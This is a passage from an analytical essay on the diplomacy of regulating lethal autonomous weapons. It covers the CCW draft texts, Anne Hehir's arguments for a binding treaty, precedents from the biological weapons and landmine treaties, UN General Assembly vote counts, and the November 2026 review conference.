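Under the December draft, states were also to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon chooses targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", fearing that states would interpret it too loosely. Either way, each state would review its own weapons, and its rivals would have to trust the result. Investigators can sometimes examine the code after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but that is too late to prevent the attack.

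### What CCW members kept and what they cut

The draft text was always narrower than the treaty Hehir wants. The December 2025 version prohibited any attack on civilians and the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law, all of which existing law already forbids. It also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, which is close to the ICRC's first ban. Because it did not ban targeting people, a well-tested sentry gun in a war zone could have been legal.

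By July 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had also dropped the restriction on targets. The ICRC said in its working paper that the two gaps "significantly undermine" the draft. It proposed clauses to fill both, but still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The draft became weaker in the final session, from 31 August to 4 September. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. The cut matters for Hehir's worry about armed groups and border agencies, because rules that cover only use do little to stop a company from selling the weapons.

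More was removed before the members adopted the report by consensus the next day. At the preparatory meeting the following week, France listed what was missing, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission and details of testing. The limits on changing missions may have been removed very late. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still stating for the record how it understood a clause about mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September.

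Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats used the last 15 hours to delete wording that required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The public record supports the timing but does not show which countries were responsible. The ICRC had listed predictability among the elements that states must keep, and it is central to the ICRC's first ban.

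The members did agree on a definition, after failing to for years. In den Bosch explained on 4 September that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed for. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by calling an autonomous drone a reconnaissance aircraft. A weapon is still autonomous if people pick only a class of targets and the weapon selects within it. This would include the Zaporizhzhia drone if the investigators are right about it.

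The final report also kept the two tiers and the phrase "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations. That seems right about the structure, but Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice, and Türkiye said the phrase set no new legal standard. Holland Michel's complaint about vagueness therefore applies more strongly to the adopted text than to the one he criticised in April.

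## Why she wants binding law, and where it could be made

The text that CCW members adopted in September 2026 created no new legal duties, and neither did the voluntary principles that came before it. A government can endorse a voluntary principle and later ignore it without breaking any law. If it ratifies a treaty, it has a legal duty to every other party to comply, usually has to bring its own laws into line, and remains bound until it formally withdraws. Hehir told Axios that people should know which governments are pursuing autonomous weapons, "so that when a treaty comes, we can hold them accountable".

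If a state that had only signed a declaration installed sentry guns along its border that fire at people on their own, its neighbours could call this irresponsible. Under the treaty Hehir wants, they could call it illegal and demand that a member state stop, and that state's own courts might have a law to apply. A determined government could still refuse. Hehir compared rules for weapons with the laws behind "safe cars, planes, trains, and bridges", but an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe plane, and no international body would have that power over a state's drones.

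She does not think everything has to go into a treaty. Military powers are "not going to hold hands with their adversaries" in public, she said, but they could agree behind the scenes not to use systems that both had tested and found too risky. She offered nuclear command as a model, saying that the United States and China both rejected letting an algorithm launch a weapon. Seven months later, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement supports her optimism about quiet diplomacy, but it was a fairly easy promise because neither country was known to want automated launches. Both are, however, investing heavily in autonomous drones.

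### What the voluntary texts leave out

The 11 guiding principles of 2019 do not ban any autonomous weapons or limit their targets, where they can operate or for how long. Some CCW members saw the principles only as a start. Algeria called them "not an end in themselves", and Sri Lanka said they were neither meant to be a regulatory framework nor sufficient as one, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Their main strength is that Russia and the United States accepted them.

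Two more texts came out of REAIM, a 2023 summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. The United States introduced its Political Declaration there, under which military AI "should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". The Future of Life Institute objects in its guide that the declaration does not rule out any autonomous weapon, even one that people cannot control. The Institute adds that the declaration's commitments are "considered to be among the weakest" of the voluntary ones, but its source is Stop Killer Robots, a fellow campaigner.

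The summit's Call to Action invites states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles". It sets no limits on making or using the weapons and does not mention binding rules, so each state can decide what responsible use means.

These criticisms are accurate, but both texts cover military AI in general, including decision support software. There may be only voluntary texts on such software for some time.

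The strongest wording in the guide, that "final human determination should apply" to life-and-death decisions, comes from a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. All 193 members adopted it, including Russia; the United States was not a member then. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its own final target, Russia disregarded the recommendation within five years, and nobody could take Russia to court for that.

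Opponents of a treaty think existing law is enough. The guide cites a 2021 statement in which the United States said that humanitarian law and national efforts to implement it were sufficient. Israel also considers existing law sufficient and sees "operational advantages" in the weapons. India considers a treaty premature and does not want to widen the "technology gap" between states. The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and that a government willing to break it would break a new treaty too.

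This is a good objection to much of the control test, which overlaps with existing law, but not to the ban on targeting people, which existing law does not contain. Another weakness of relying on national policy is that governments change. Barack Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump's first administration lifted the restriction in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to scrap it again in December 2025.

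### Biological and chemical weapons

Hehir's main precedent comes from the Cold War. She told Axios that biological and chemical weapons were once "an exciting emerging new technology", until the major powers decided the risks outweighed the benefits and made strict, binding agreements.

Hehir wants states to act before autonomous weapons spread, and biological weapons are a much better precedent for that than chemical weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. States acted against chemical weapons only after armies had used them on a huge scale in the First World War. They banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but did not ban possession until 1993.

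The biological treaty also failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, which signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who might have found it. Still, the treaty made biological weapons shameful enough that the Soviet government went to great lengths to hide the programme, and no state today openly claims a right to such weapons.

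Armies also have stronger reasons to want autonomous weapons than they had to want biological ones, which weakens the comparison. Generals had good reasons to doubt the value of germs, which act slowly and drift with the wind. Hehir said that autonomous weapons were in their "hype phase" and that armies would come to doubt their value too. Since then, armies in Ukraine have moved towards more autonomy because jamming defeats their piloted drones. They have a practical reason beyond hype, though they may be wrong about the risks.

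She cited the example of biological weapons again when Axios asked about terrorists, who she said do not use them because "we created safeguards for them to make it harder". Some have tried, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin before it released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological attacks failed largely because the science was hard. Building an autonomous drone is getting easier, and no government could control the parts as tightly as it can control dangerous germs.

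In its guide, FLI answers the claim that the world is too tense for a new treaty by pointing out that states concluded both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. But Washington and Moscow wanted both treaties and drafted much of them together. These precedents show that hostile powers can agree on something that suits them both. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia have so far agreed mainly in opposing new law.

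### Landmines and the states outside a treaty

FLI's guide says a treaty could work even if some countries don't join, because treaties also affect countries outside them. For example, it notes that the United States, Russia and China never ratified the 1997 landmine treaty, but all three "adopted policies to limit the use and production of anti-personnel mines".

This was already misleading about Russia when FLI published the guide in August 2024, since Russian forces had by then laid anti-personnel mines across large parts of Ukraine. It was more accurate about the United States, which had stopped exporting such mines and, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, had not used them since the Gulf War of 1991. But three months after the guide came out, Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

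Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, after announcing in 2025 that they would. Each borders Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. This is probably the most damaging precedent for FLI's argument, because the treaty was supposed to put pressure on states outside it, and instead a state outside it put pressure on members to leave. A state that faces Russian autonomous drones might reason the same way about a treaty on autonomous weapons.

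Binding law did make some difference to how these states left. They had to notify the other parties, explain their reasons and wait six months. A party at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced a "suspension" in 2025, which the treaty does not provide for. By contrast, Hegseth needed only a memo to change American policy. About 160 states are still in the treaty, most of them far from Russia.

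FLI also argues that a treaty could keep the weapons from spreading within a region even if a great power stayed out. "Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons are available to all", FLI writes in its guide, but wide availability makes spread harder to prevent. A treaty could stop its members from making and selling complete weapons, and FLI notes that Germany and the Netherlands, which have had some involvement in production or use, support binding rules. The treaty would do less to stop an armed group from buying a drone and a small computer separately. It would also leave out many of the largest producers, unless the United States and China supplemented it with an informal agreement, as FLI suggests they might.

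### Checking what the software does

Inspectors can count missiles and test a factory for banned chemicals. They would learn much less from visiting a drone factory, because a later software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. Few governments would also be willing to show a rival their targeting code.

Some violations would still be visible. A row of guns that shoots people when no guards are nearby is hard to hide. Wreckage without an antenna, like that in Zaporizhzhia, is good evidence that nobody was controlling the drone when it struck, although a manufacturer could easily fit an antenna and leave it unused. States could also require each weapon to keep a secure record of its attacks. That would help a government trying to prove its innocence, but other governments could refuse to hand over the record or say that the explosion had destroyed it.

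The landmine treaty has no routine inspections either. Its members report their stockpiles and destroy them, and outsiders look for mines in the ground. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also do some good without inspectors, particularly in restraining police forces and border agencies, whose equipment is often in public view. Verification matters much more for Hehir's argument that rivals should stop racing, because each side would have to believe that the other had stopped. The Soviet case shows how long a government can hide a programme, even one that needs laboratories and factories.

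### From Geneva to New York

Hehir wanted to take the issue from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to the UN General Assembly. A CCW treaty would need Russia's agreement, she told Axios in April 2024, "and they're just not going to do that." In the General Assembly, she said, a treaty would need only a two-thirds majority, "which we already have, if you presented it now." She also favored the Assembly because it includes more of the Asian and African countries where she expected the weapons to appear.

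Hehir described the General Assembly's voting rule correctly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly decides important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Other questions need only a simple majority. States that abstain do not count as voting, so the size of the majority depends heavily on what undecided governments do.

The count closest in date to her claim, in FLI's guide from four months later, lists 119 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 10 against and 59 undeclared. If all the undeclared states had abstained, 92% of the votes would have been in favour. If all of them had voted no, the share would have been 63%, just short of the required two-thirds. At least 50 of the 59 would have had to vote no to defeat the proposal. Her claim was therefore very probably right, though it was a forecast that no vote had tested.

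Support has grown a little since. *The Political Landscape* (2025), citing Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, reported 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided in April 2025. On those figures, 53 of the 54 undecided states would have had to vote no to prevent a two-thirds majority. By September 2026, 130 states were in favour, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is exactly two-thirds of the 195 countries in the 2025 count. The count appears to include the Holy See and Palestine, which cannot vote on resolutions. If both are among the 130 and every other state voted no, the supporters would be one vote short.

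That case is very unlikely, judging by the Assembly's yearly resolutions on the subject. The full Assembly adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The First Committee approved the second by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The third asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations" and still drew only 5 votes against, with 156 in favour and 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

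The larger uncertainty is whether supporters of a treaty would vote to negotiate it in New York. The count of 130 includes states that expressed general support at any time since the monitoring began, some of them on a generous reading of their positions. FLI's guide lists China as a supporter, although China said it would back negotiations "if and when conditions are ripe". Only 76 states had endorsed the CCW's draft as a basis for negotiations by September 2026, and some of those had never explicitly asked for a binding treaty.

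Assembly resolutions are not binding, as Computer Weekly noted when the first one on autonomous weapons passed. The Assembly could open negotiations and later adopt a treaty by majority, which would prevent Russia from blocking it. But the treaty would bind Russia, like any other state, only if Russia ratified it.

By September 2026 Hehir was supporting one more attempt to start treaty negotiations through the CCW in Geneva. That month FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and others, where ministers asked the CCW's November conference to open negotiations. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) quotes Hehir as saying, "The clear next step is to launch treaty negotiations". This was consistent with her earlier position, because the great powers would take part in any CCW negotiations,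 and a refusal to negotiate would strengthen the case for leaving the CCW.

### The November 2026 review conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to Geneva with a proposal to negotiate. The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. In a video message, António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

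Most members wanted a binding instrument, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were ready to finish in a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the private bargaining over the wording step by step. The article appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but Farge's report for Reuters gives the same broad account.

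By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates still dispute. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The proposal on Friday afternoon was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, though nobody seemed to know what the term meant. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

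The majority then made a series of concessions. During the night it gave up the protocol for an instrument that would mix binding rules with voluntary ones. The text at first kept "the presumption of a protocol", but the majority then dropped that too. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed that the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed.

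The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, which goes slightly further than the old mandate to formulate only "elements" of one. CCW members could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, but any one of them could block it. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, said the next task was to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The two tiers therefore remain on the agenda, although Russia would not accept the wording for them.

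Thöni called the deal a significant achievement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu did too, but she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

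Max Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, called the result "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Hehir had taken essentially the same position in 2024, and the conference bore out her prediction about Russia.

### Whether to leave the CCW

States have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before. After CCW members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada led a separate process that produced the 1997 treaty, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions a decade later. Neither process needed the General Assembly, so the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is closer to what Hehir proposed. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that required consensus, and its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

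The obvious drawback is that the main military powers would probably stay out. Russia never joined the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed it but did not ratify it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which also came out of an Assembly vote. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and China would do nothing to prevent the accidental war over Taiwan that Hehir fears, but it could still keep border guns out of the countries that joined.

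Supporters can reply that the CCW does not offer a treaty with the great powers either, only two more years of work on a text that Russia or the United States can then veto. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, had already argued that the CCW would never agree to a negotiating mandate. Armies will also be harder to persuade once they have bought the weapons and trained with them.

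Another worry is that two sets of talks would interfere with each other. Small delegations would struggle to attend both, the two texts might define the weapons differently, and governments that dislike one could say they were waiting for the other. Opponents already delay in a similar way. FLI's guide says they have "repeatedly seized on new CCW mandates as a reason to keep talking", and the current mandate runs to 2028. States that start a separate process could reduce the duplication by starting with the CCW's definition and two tiers, then restoring the ban on targeting people that the CCW left out.

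Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has criticised the debate as all-or-nothing. Some useful work needs no treaty. Governments could share their methods for testing weapons, agree on what records a weapon should keep, or set up a hotline for incidents between autonomous systems. Rivals might accept a hotline long before they accepted a ban, and it would address accidental escalation directly.

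The criticism applies less to Hehir than to some other campaigners, since she accepts regulated autonomy and private understandings between rivals. She could also answer that modest steps become a problem when governments offer them in place of law, and she might fairly say this of the Political Declaration. A modest step such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not protect someone crossing a border guarded by a sentry gun.
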